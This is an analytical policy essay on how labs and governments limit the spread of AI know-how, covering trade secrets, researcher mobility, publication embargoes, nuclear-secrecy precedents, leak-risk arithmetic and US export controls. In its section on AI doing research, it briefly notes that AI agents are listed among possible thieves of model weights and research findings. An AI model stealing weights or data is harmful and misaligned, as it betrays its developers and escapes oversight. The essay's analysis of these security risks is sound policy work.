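# Limiting the Spread of AI Know-How: Contracts, Personnel Measures and Controls on Assistance

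## AI know-how and the ways it spreads

AI know-how is the knowledge and skill needed to build or run artificial intelligence systems, whether or not anyone has written it down. It includes the design of a model, the order of the steps in training it, and an engineer's sense of why a job on ten thousand chips has stalled. Alongside the better-known export controls on chips, governments and AI companies try to limit the spread of know-how through contracts, lawsuits, prosecutions, licence requirements for helping foreigners, and rules about who may work on what. A person can remember know-how and take it to another employer or country without copying a file, a difficulty that chip controls do not face.

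Most of the concern centres on frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab makes a model out of computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. The result is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that stolen weights give a thief one model to use at once, while stolen know-how, such as a training method, can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use the method.

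### What a frontier lab knows

Part of a lab's private knowledge concerns the model itself. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists model architectures (the design of the model), training recipes (the sequence of steps that optimises it), practical know-how and new research ideas. Toner heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A lab's private knowledge also includes data methods, such as how to clean trillions of words of text, which sources to mix, and when to change the mixture during training.

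A lab also knows what did not work. Testing an idea on a small scale is cheap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, and developers can only find out which by running larger, more expensive experiments. Someone who obtains a lab's record of failures can therefore skip some of those experiments.

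Another skill is keeping a very large training job running. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training above 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as a long exercise in running many machines at once. Its examples come from Solar Open, a model of 102 billion parameters. When the developers went from 16 machines to 60, throughput fell by about 22 percent, and they had to retune how the machines shared the work. Correcting a single mismatch in number formats made training 13.7 percent faster. Neither fix is a scientific discovery, but a team that lacks such fixes loses weeks of chip time.

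Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effect of developers' private techniques from progress shared across the field. They related the scores of 809 language models on a broad test to each model's training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. They counted any gain that compute and shared progress did not explain as a company effect. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance.

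That result counts against the idea that a frontier lab's lead rests mainly on secrets. But it probably understates the importance of know-how, because the method takes the amount of compute as given, and a lab can't use that much compute unless it can keep thousands of chips working together. The result also suggests that a developer short of chips stands to gain most from another lab's methods.

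### Written knowledge, algorithmic secrets and tacit knowledge

Some know-how is recorded in code, design documents, configuration files and experiment logs. A custom training pipeline alone may take tens of thousands of lines of code. Most labs keep such records private, but the developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open-source language models, have published theirs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an idea of what the private records contain. It covers "loss spikes", sudden jumps in a model's prediction error during training. It gives the numerical rule the developers use to detect a spike, reports how often they had to return a run to an earlier saved state, and notes that the gradient norm, which might have served as an alarm, gives little warning. A competent reader can apply all of this without contact with the developers.

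Algorithmic secrets are unpublished insights about how to design and train models. They are often short enough to remember, and Toner says they usually run to a few sentences, perhaps one. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that anyone who had learned the core of this technique before it was published could have greatly improved any large language model they could train. They also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, rests on an idea that one researcher could have explained to another at a party.

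Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. *Hivemind* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's description of it, "we can know more than we can tell". In a technical team it includes the reasons behind old design decisions and the memory of past failures. Engineers who have dealt with a few hundred failures in AI training jobs, for example, know where to look first when another occurs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such failures at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. It counted 38,236 failures with a clear error signal in three months, and another 5,948 without one, such as jobs that hung or slowed for no visible reason. One job on 1,000 chips took 28 separate runs in ten days. In another case chips were producing wrong results without raising an error, and the engineers needed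 more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines.

The ByteDance case also shows that tacit know-how can be written down. The engineers built much of their experience into software that detects and isolates faults automatically, and then published a paper about it. The same know-how can also exist in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in code, in an internal memo and in its inventors' heads, so securing the code leaves the other two copies unprotected. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) stresses that written instructions are never complete, and that readers usually need some tacit knowledge to interpret them.

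### Channels of spread

Security specialists worry most about know-how spreading through ordinary job changes. Algorithmic secrets often travel, in Toner's words, "inside the heads of researchers who move from one employer to another", and some of those moves cross borders. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, so a single departure can matter. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). It can be hard to distinguish hiring a person from acquiring a former employer's secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, and alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

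Publication is the most open channel and was the normal one for most of the field's history. It works well for knowledge that can be written down but poorly for tacit knowledge. Scher expects that if the leading labs neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders could learn only from the open-source community, and would perhaps be several months behind the frontier.

Theft takes several forms. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted former Google employee Linwei Ding of taking large volumes of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 methods of attack, many of them technical, but the 20 specialists they consulted worried most about human ones, such as bribery, planted job candidates and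 careless talk at conferences. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, mentions Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as suspects alongside China.

Technical assistance means that an expert helps someone else do the work, for instance by training a client's staff or finding the fault in a client's cluster. It can happen without any documents changing hands. People pick up tacit knowledge mainly by working beside those who already have it, and trial and error is a slow substitute, so assistance can pass on knowledge that a stolen file leaves out. People can also pass on this knowledge when they change jobs. Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, said of tighter travel and visa rules that "what stops moving is the tacit layer" (*The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, 2026, an excerpt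 from an article by the broadcaster CNA).

Know-how also spreads through business relations. Axios describes frontier labs as competitors that invest in one another, buy one another's services and rely on the same cloud providers. Suppliers hold sensitive material too. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which provides training data to leading US labs. Customers may infer parts of a model's design just from its behaviour and speed, or train their own model on its outputs, a practice known as distillation.

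### Item measures and non-item measures

In export law, an item is a good, piece of software or body of technology that an authority can list and license. A non-item measure applies instead to a person, an activity or a relationship. For example, requiring an export licence for certain chip blueprints is an item measure, while barring an engineer from advising a foreign chipmaker, regardless of what documents the engineer brings, is a non-item measure.

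Export law covers some knowledge, which it calls "technology". Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that these controls are tied to particular listed items and cover only the information required to reach an item's controlled performance. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they mostly fail this test, and information in the public domain is generally exempt. Much of what a frontier lab knows is therefore not tied to any listed item, which is the main reason for the interest in non-item measures.

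Those measures differ in whom they bind and who can enforce them. The table below lists the common ones and, for comparison, one measure that applies to items.

| Whom it binds | Typical measure | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Confidentiality agreement (no disclosure or use of specified information); non-compete (no work for a rival for a set time) | The company, then a court |
| Customer | Terms of service that forbid training a competing model on the outputs | The company, by closing accounts; then a court |
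| Supplier or partner | Confidentiality and security clauses | The company, then a court |
| Citizen or resident | Licence requirement for technical help to foreigners; secrecy order on a patent application | A regulator or the patent office, backed by criminal courts |
| Foreign visitor or worker | Visa vetting | Immigration authorities |
| Foreign visitor or worker | Licence for access to listed technology (an item measure) | The export regulator |

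A contract binds only the parties to it. A lab can sue a former researcher for breach, but it has no contract with a stranger the researcher talked to, so against that person it must rely on trade secret law or the state. A regulator can restrict people who never signed a contract, but only as far as a statute allows.

Some measures fall into more than one category. The licence in the last row is triggered by a listed technology but applies to a person, since US law treats the release of such technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Companies manage compliance through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may access controlled information and under what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that frontier labs adopt these plans and vet staff with the most sensitive access more closely. The company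 writes and runs the plan, and the regulator sets out what it expects the plan to contain.

### Why some want limits and others object

The military argument is that advanced AI will decide the balance of power between states, so a country that lets its methods leak is arming its rivals. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued early on that the key technical breakthroughs should be guarded as closely as the blueprints of a bomber or a nuclear submarine. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the United States must not let its progress strengthen China's security apparatus.

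Companies want to limit the spread of know-how to keep a commercial lead. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reported that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Company and government interests overlap only partly. A lab wants to keep its methods from every competitor, including domestic ones, while a government worried about foreign armies has little reason to care which domestic firm employs a given researcher.

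Preventing misuse is a separate aim. Techniques that improve a model after its main training are often cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to strengthen publicly available models, in the worst case for weapons. Scher considers how states could verify an international halt to research that might lead to superintelligence. He also acknowledges that, without safeguards, governments could use the measures he proposes for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research.

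Scientists object to secrecy on the grounds that their field advances by open publication. The usual precedent for secrecy is nuclear physics, where Leo Szilard and others withheld papers from 1940 and where US law later treated weapons information as secret from the moment of its creation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) presents that law as a ready model for AI research, subject to constitutional limits. In *AI Policy Levers* (2021), Fischer, Leung and colleagues thought it very unlikely to be used for AI unless national security concerns rose substantially. They expected a strong backlash from researchers and noted that many legal experts would consider its use for AI unconstitutional. Security concerns have risen a good deal since 2021, but the constitutional objection does not depend on them.

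Restrictions on changing jobs reduce workers' pay and choice of jobs, and broad secrecy clauses can stop them from speaking freely about dangers. AI researchers at Google have asked the company to drop contract clauses that they say could silence warnings, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Toner's testimony suggests that protecting secrets conflicts little with allowing warnings, because the information the public most needs, such as the results of risk tests and the goals that developers train into their models, overlaps very little with the architectures and recipes that a competitor would want. A carefully drafted clause can therefore keep the recipes secret while still allowing workers to warn the public.

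One objection, based on competition, is that measures that keep know-how from foreign rivals may also keep it from domestic start-ups, and so entrench the firms that already lead. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* raises a similar concern about competition between countries, arguing that rules that make US labs reluctant to hire foreigners would send researchers to competitors abroad, especially China.

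Others doubt that restriction can achieve much. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, and concludes that leads in AI last months, not years. Abiri is arguing against deregulation, but the figures are equally relevant to secrecy. However, much know-how moved freely during that period, so they cannot show how fast the gap would have closed under tighter limits. Advocates of restriction can also reply that a lead of a few months matters more once AI systems speed up their own development, which CNAS says they are beginning to do.

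## Deciding what to keep secret and for how long

Secrecy slows the research of whoever imposes it, and it achieves nothing for knowledge that rivals already have. A lab or a government therefore has to choose which pieces of know-how to protect. It can ask the same questions of each one:

- Is it already public? Papers, open-source code or the behaviour of a released model may have given it away.
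- Could a rival find it alone, and how soon? The answer sets the longest time for which secrecy can be worth anything.
- Does using it take scarce chips? If so, chip controls already do part of the work.
- Does using it take a trained team? If so, a leaked document helps a rival less than its contents suggest.

For example, if a rival would work out a training method unaided in nine months, keeping it secret for two years gives at most nine months of advantage. Secrecy during the remaining fifteen months has drawbacks but no benefit.

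Estimates of how soon rivals would catch up are rough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) projects that if US developers stopped work unilaterally, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A particular method can stay secret for longer, because rivals may reach the same performance another way, but keeping it secret is then less valuable. Fist, Khan and colleagues believe that most or all frontier companies in both countries already understand the field's general technical metrics, except for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 set of proposals led by two researchers at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank).

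### Computing power needed to discover a method and to use it

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 important innovations in pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and finds that about half took fewer than eight H100 chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computing operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware. The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight older chips. By Barnett's figures, the whole machine had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

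Some innovations need many chips but hardly any computing time. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. One of these, ZeRO, still needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s because it spreads training over many chips.

Barnett concluded that US controls on chip exports are unlikely to slow the discovery of new algorithms in rival states, which already have enough hardware for it. But the study probably understates the computing power that discovery takes. It counts only published experiments, which leaves out most failures, and it often misses later tests of whether an idea holds up in large models. It also covers no innovations from closed labs. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year.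 If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

Using an innovation is a separate matter from finding it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute new methods save, and whether the saving depends on the size of the training job. If an old method needs an amount of compute C to reach a certain performance, and a new method needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C). If f(C) is 2 for every C, the new method halves the compute every developer needs. If f(C) grows with C, the developers with the most chips gain most.

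Researchers swapped out the modern components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the gain did not appear to depend on scale. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate figures predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times over an older design, while the measured gain was 7.9 times. A lab that judges its secrets by what each one achieves alone will therefore overestimate their combined value.

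Two changes behaved differently. One was the move from LSTMs, the earlier standard design for language models, to transformers. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Extrapolating to the training jobs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88 percent of the improvement they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to these two changes. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

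The transformer appears in both studies, and it shows that a method can take little compute to discover and still mainly benefit those with enormous computing power. A thief with a few dozen chips would gain little from such a secret, but a company with a large cluster, even one smaller than the leader's, could gain a lot. This qualifies the earlier point that developers short of chips gain most from other labs' methods. They have the greatest need, but some of the best methods increase their effective computing power by a smaller multiple.

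The content of a leak also matters. Rivals may already have an idea on a list of fifty that worked in small models but not know that this one also works in full-size models, and a single leaked sentence can tell them.

### What the nuclear record says about trained teams

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) is the best-known study of whether secrets are useful without skill. It argues that nuclear bomb design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability if designers stopped work and trained no successors. Later builders would have to reinvent much of that knowledge, even if the textbooks survived.

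Mackenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from the history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Physicists expected the design to be simple once they had the uranium or plutonium. According to the pair's newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join because the job would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

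Other countries' attempts to copy the atomic bomb provide further evidence. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. With Stalin's full backing, Soviet scientists took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original project. They spent much of that time producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, so a lack of tacit knowledge cannot explain the whole delay.

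A case inside the United States avoids that problem. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, describes the second US weapons laboratory, founded at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. This comparison is also imperfect, because the designers were trying unfamiliar designs and materials.

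MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff. Designers insisted that their simulation programs, some a million lines long, did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States had full design experience. Dennis adds that a laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer.

The study, as reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, concedes that later programmes know from earlier ones how hard the task is, that engineers can bring relevant skills from civilian nuclear power, and that a crude bomb may need much less expertise. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but probably does not stop it.

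In one respect, a new AI developer with a stolen training recipe and a large cluster but no experienced engineers would be in roughly Livermore's position. Its staff would need far longer than an experienced team to diagnose each failure in a training job.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker between existing frontier labs. These labs already have experienced teams, so one often needs only a short piece of information from another. AI engineers also get more practice, because they can run many small experiments in a week, while bomb designers had only a small number of tests to learn from. States tried to stop weapons scientists from moving between national programmes, but there are thousands of AI researchers and they change employers often. Tacit knowledge therefore protects a lab against newcomers for perhaps a year or two, but gives it little protection against its closest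 competitors.

The table applies the questions to several kinds of know-how. The last column is a judgement, and a lab with unusual rivals might reach a different one.

| Know-how | Could a rival find it alone? | What using it takes | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relations between compute, data and performance | Leading rivals probably know them | A large cluster | Publish |
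| A short insight that has worked at full size | The idea, often cheaply; the proof that it works, only at great cost | A competent team and many chips | A small circle, for months, with a date for review |
| Records of failed large experiments | Only by repeating them | A competent team | Restrict the collection; single results matter less |
| Skill in keeping a cluster running | Yes, with practice | Work alongside experienced staff | Keep the staff; locking up documents adds little |
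| Results of risk tests | Not needed to build a model | Nothing | Publish, without details that would help an attacker |

### How many people can know

How long a secret lasts also depends on how many people know it. Suppose that each of n people independently has the same chance p of passing it on in a given year. The chance that all of them keep quiet that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

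If p, the chance that any one person leaks the secret within a year, is 0.5 percent (a figure chosen for illustration), each person is 99.5 percent likely to stay silent for the year. The chance that 200 people all stay silent is 0.995^200, or about 0.37, so a secret they share has a 63 percent chance of leaking within the year. With 20 people, the chance is 9.5 percent. If the risk stays constant over time, the same formula gives the chance for other periods.

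| People who know | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 50 | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 200 | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

When p is small, the risk of a leak depends almost entirely on n multiplied by p. Halving each person's chance of leaking, through better vetting or better treatment of staff, helps about as much as halving the number of people who know the secret. Both are hard to do on the scale required. To keep the yearly risk of a leak at 10 percent when 200 people know the secret, a lab would need to lower p to about 0.05 percent, or one leaker a year among 1,900 people.

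The assumption of independence is wrong, because an intruder in a company's messaging system, like the one at OpenAI in 2023, can take a secret no matter how few people know it. If such a break-in has a 5 percent chance each year, the total risk rises from 9.5 to 14 percent for the circle of 20, but only from 63 to 65 percent for the circle of 200, so good computer security matters more for small circles.

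Leaks also come in clusters, for instance when a competitor hires most of a team. For the same average p, clustering makes a year without any leak more likely, because several leaks fall in the same year. People also differ in how likely they are to leak. If one member of the circle of 20 is careless enough to have a 20 percent chance of leaking, the yearly risk nearly triples to 27 percent. The formula is therefore useful for comparing one circle with another, but not for forecasting. It also counts every leak equally, including those that reach people who can't use them.

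Keeping a result within a small circle can hinder research. Colleagues outside the circle can't build on the result or notice a mistake in it, and they may use chips to repeat an experiment that someone else in the lab knows has failed. A lab can instead divide a recipe so that each group knows only its own part. But the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues measured suggests that parts of a recipe affect one another, and someone has to see them together to find out how. A lab may also underestimate how many people it needs to include, as physicists did at Los Alamos, where a job they thought a small group could do took thousands. A narrow circle works well for a short insight that few people need in their daily work, but poorly for running a large training job.

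### Labs that hold back their papers

Labs' own decisions about secrecy have mainly been to publish less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the newspaper, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says that researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management refused some papers, including ones with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. According to *Shifting Tides*, a post on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the rules save researchers wasted effort by making clear early what they can publish, and that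 it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

A six-month embargo on a new method is defensible on the questions above, because it lasts about as long as the estimated lead over the nearest Chinese company and other researchers still get the result in the end. Some of the other refusals are harder to justify. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back work in which Google's own models did badly, along with research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. A competitor could not use such a comparison to build a better model, so withholding it protects a reputation rather than know-how.

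Some safety documents have also been late and short on detail. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model as a public preview and only three weeks later published a six-page "model card", a summary of a model's properties and tests. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes a letter in which the lawmakers complained that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". They regarded the delay as breaking a commitment Google had made at an international summit. Trade secrecy is a poor reason for leaving such results out, given Toner's distinction between risk results and training recipes.

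By 2026 it was normal for AI companies to say little about their methods. Fist and colleagues describe public disclosure about the science of AI development as minimal, even from companies that release their model weights. They contrast this with 2020, when OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data, and with 2022, when Google published detailed findings on how compute, data and design affect performance.

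### Government powers over publication

The US government can stop some inventions from being published. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office refers applications that might harm national security to defence agencies, and it can order an inventor to keep an invention secret. Fischer and colleagues report 5,915 orders in force in 2020, of which 21 applied to private inventors. An order lasts for up to a year, and the office can renew it. An inventor who violates an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Act entitles inventors to compensation, but private inventors seldom get any, because the secrecy prevents them from showing what their inventions would have earned.

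This power is poorly suited to AI because it covers only patent applications. An application has to explain an invention fully enough for others to reproduce it, so a lab that wants to keep a training method secret has good reason not to file one. The Act also does not cover a paper that a researcher posts online before filing. Annual renewal is sensible because it makes someone ask whether a secret still matters. But the total number of orders has risen slowly since at least 2005, so renewal alone does not guarantee that secrets expire.

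Voluntary review has worked better in at least one field, cryptography. By the end of the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, feared that academic papers on the subject would damage its work. A study group that met from 1980 proposed that researchers send the agency certain papers when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA asked for few reviews. It sometimes requested small changes and in a few cases asked scientists to hold back results. In other cases it helped researchers get secrecy orders lifted. There was less conflict over this arrangement than over encryption exports in the 1990s. But it could not bind anyone who disagreed, and in 1989 a computer scientist circulated a paper on encryption over the NSA's objections.

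Fischer and colleagues doubted in 2021 that such a scheme would suit AI, where researchers value openness highly and post findings online almost immediately. That objection is now weaker for frontier labs, which already hold papers for months of internal review. A government reviewer could join that review without adding much delay. The objection still applies to universities and to the many small groups that publish freely.

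The strictest US secrecy rule, known as "born secret", makes nuclear weapons information secret from its creation. It dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, extends to the production of bomb materials, and covers even the ideas of a private researcher who has never had government money or seen a government document. Congress wrote it for a field that the government had funded and kept secret from the start of the wartime bomb project. By contrast, private companies fund most leading AI research, and much of the field's basic knowledge is already published.

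The government tried to enforce the rule against a magazine in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive* with conjectures about how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily barred publication in March 1979. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with the First Amendment.

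The attempt also backfired, as MacKenzie recounts. The lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses. Gathering information about the hydrogen bomb became a cause for defenders of free speech. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a 1956 weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Within about ten years, enough material was public for an illustrated coffee-table book.

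For AI, the most serious problem with an official order to suppress a paper may be that it would confirm to every rival that the paper's method works. When a method succeeds only in large models, finding out that it works is the expensive part. A regulator who wants to protect such a secret has to act before the author makes it public, preferably without a court case.

### The case for publishing

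A lab that publishes gives away some of its know-how, but it also draws on what others have published. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek had developed five itself, and the other 12 came from elsewhere. Supporters of secrecy can cite this as proof that open research helps a rival, but it is equally evidence that no single lab produces most of what it needs, and that a lab in a closed field would have to rediscover a good deal at its own expense. The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, made a related complaint in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), predicting that DeepMind's limits would stifle innovation. Small companies have the most to lose, because they can't pay for large experiments themselves.

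Publication also lets outsiders check claims and work on safety. Fist and colleagues want companies to share more about the general science of AI progress and about how far they have automated their own research. This would help outside experts forecast what is coming and governments prepare. They think the commercial and strategic risks are manageable because the leading competitors already know most of the general science. They would leave this sharing voluntary. The legal duties they propose concern risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

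The argument for publishing depends on a guess about what Chinese labs know, which nobody outside those labs can easily check. A lab that keeps a method secret can still publish it later, but it can't undo publication if the guess turns out to be wrong. This is a reason to delay when in doubt, but not to keep a method secret indefinitely, because the chance that a rival has found it rises every month while secrecy continues to burden colleagues and outside researchers.

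### When AI systems do the research

The argument so far has assumed that people do the research. Scher notes that frontier companies are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, and expects the balance between human and AI work to shift substantially within several years. Most research now takes both human experts and chips, but Scher thinks it will take only chips once AI systems are good enough at it.

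This would change the answers to the questions above. A rival with capable AI researchers would rediscover methods sooner. If the nine months in the earlier example shrank to three, keeping that method secret would delay rivals for only a third as long. Tacit knowledge would also protect less. Dennis describes a similar change with PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, manufacturers built the skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. An AI system that can find the fault in a stalled training job likewise gives its users a skill that used to require an engineer's experience.

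MacKenzie's 1990s book called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. That was a fair description of programs that followed hand-written rules. Current models learn from examples, including code and records of past work, and can pick up some skills that nobody has put into words. Anyone who copies such a model also gets those skills.

Stolen weights would then be more valuable than they are today. If the stolen model can do research, the thief gets something like a research staff, with as many copies as the available chips can run. Fist and colleagues expect both weights and research findings to become more attractive to foreign intelligence services and rival companies as automation advances. They also list AI agents among the possible thieves.

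If AI systems do most of the work, fewer people may also need to know how it is done. On the earlier assumptions, cutting the number who know from 20 to five lowers the yearly risk that one of them leaks the secret from 9.5 to 2.5 percent. A 5 percent risk of a break-in would not change, so it would become the larger danger. Protection would then depend less on the loyalty of staff and more on the security of the computers that hold the weights and the records of the agents' work.

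Some human know-how would stay valuable longer than the rest. Scher points out that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute limits frontier research. If the shortage is a severe limit, even an automated researcher would have to use scarce chips to learn which ideas fail in large models. A lab's record of failed large experiments would then still be worth protecting after most of its engineers' skills had become easy to copy.

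## What export controls on goods, software and technology already cover

Once a government has decided which know-how to protect, it should check how much of it export law already covers. The main US rules for technology with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department regulates weapons separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

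### How an item control works

An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and describes an item by its technical properties. Entry 3A090, for example, covers AI chips above certain levels of processing performance. US export regulations also apply to most US items that are not on the list, but exporters can send those to most countries without a licence.

Each entry gives the reasons for the control, such as national security or regional stability, and the exporter then checks whether exports to the destination country need a licence for those reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, added a licence requirement for advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a higher risk that buyers in these countries will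 divert chips elsewhere. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The exporter then looks at who will receive the item and what they will do with it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that advanced chips need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the control by taking delivery at a European subsidiary. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk. Many of these organisations need a licence to receive even US items that aren't on the control list.

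If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides under a published policy for that type of case. BIS can change this policy without changing the list. In January 2026, for instance, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

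BIS can also require a licence for a specific transfer, even without a list entry, by sending the company an is-informed letter. The letter takes effect at once and needs no public comment.

### How the controls reach knowledge

The technology on the list is information, in any form including speech, that is needed to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer who explains a controlled manufacturing process by telephone to someone abroad has exported technology.

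Most technology entries cover "required" information, which the regulations define as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. If a chip is fast enough to be on the list, the circuit layout that gives it that speed is "required", but a textbook account of transistors is not, even though nobody could design the chip without that knowledge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the 2018 Act is looser because it refers to information that is "necessary".

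Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Letting a foreign colleague read a controlled drawing on a screen counts as a release. US permanent residents and people with asylum do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

The arms regulations treat such disclosures in much the same way, and violators can go to prison. John Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year sentence in 2009 after a jury convicted him of offenses that included giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to restricted data from an Air Force drone project.

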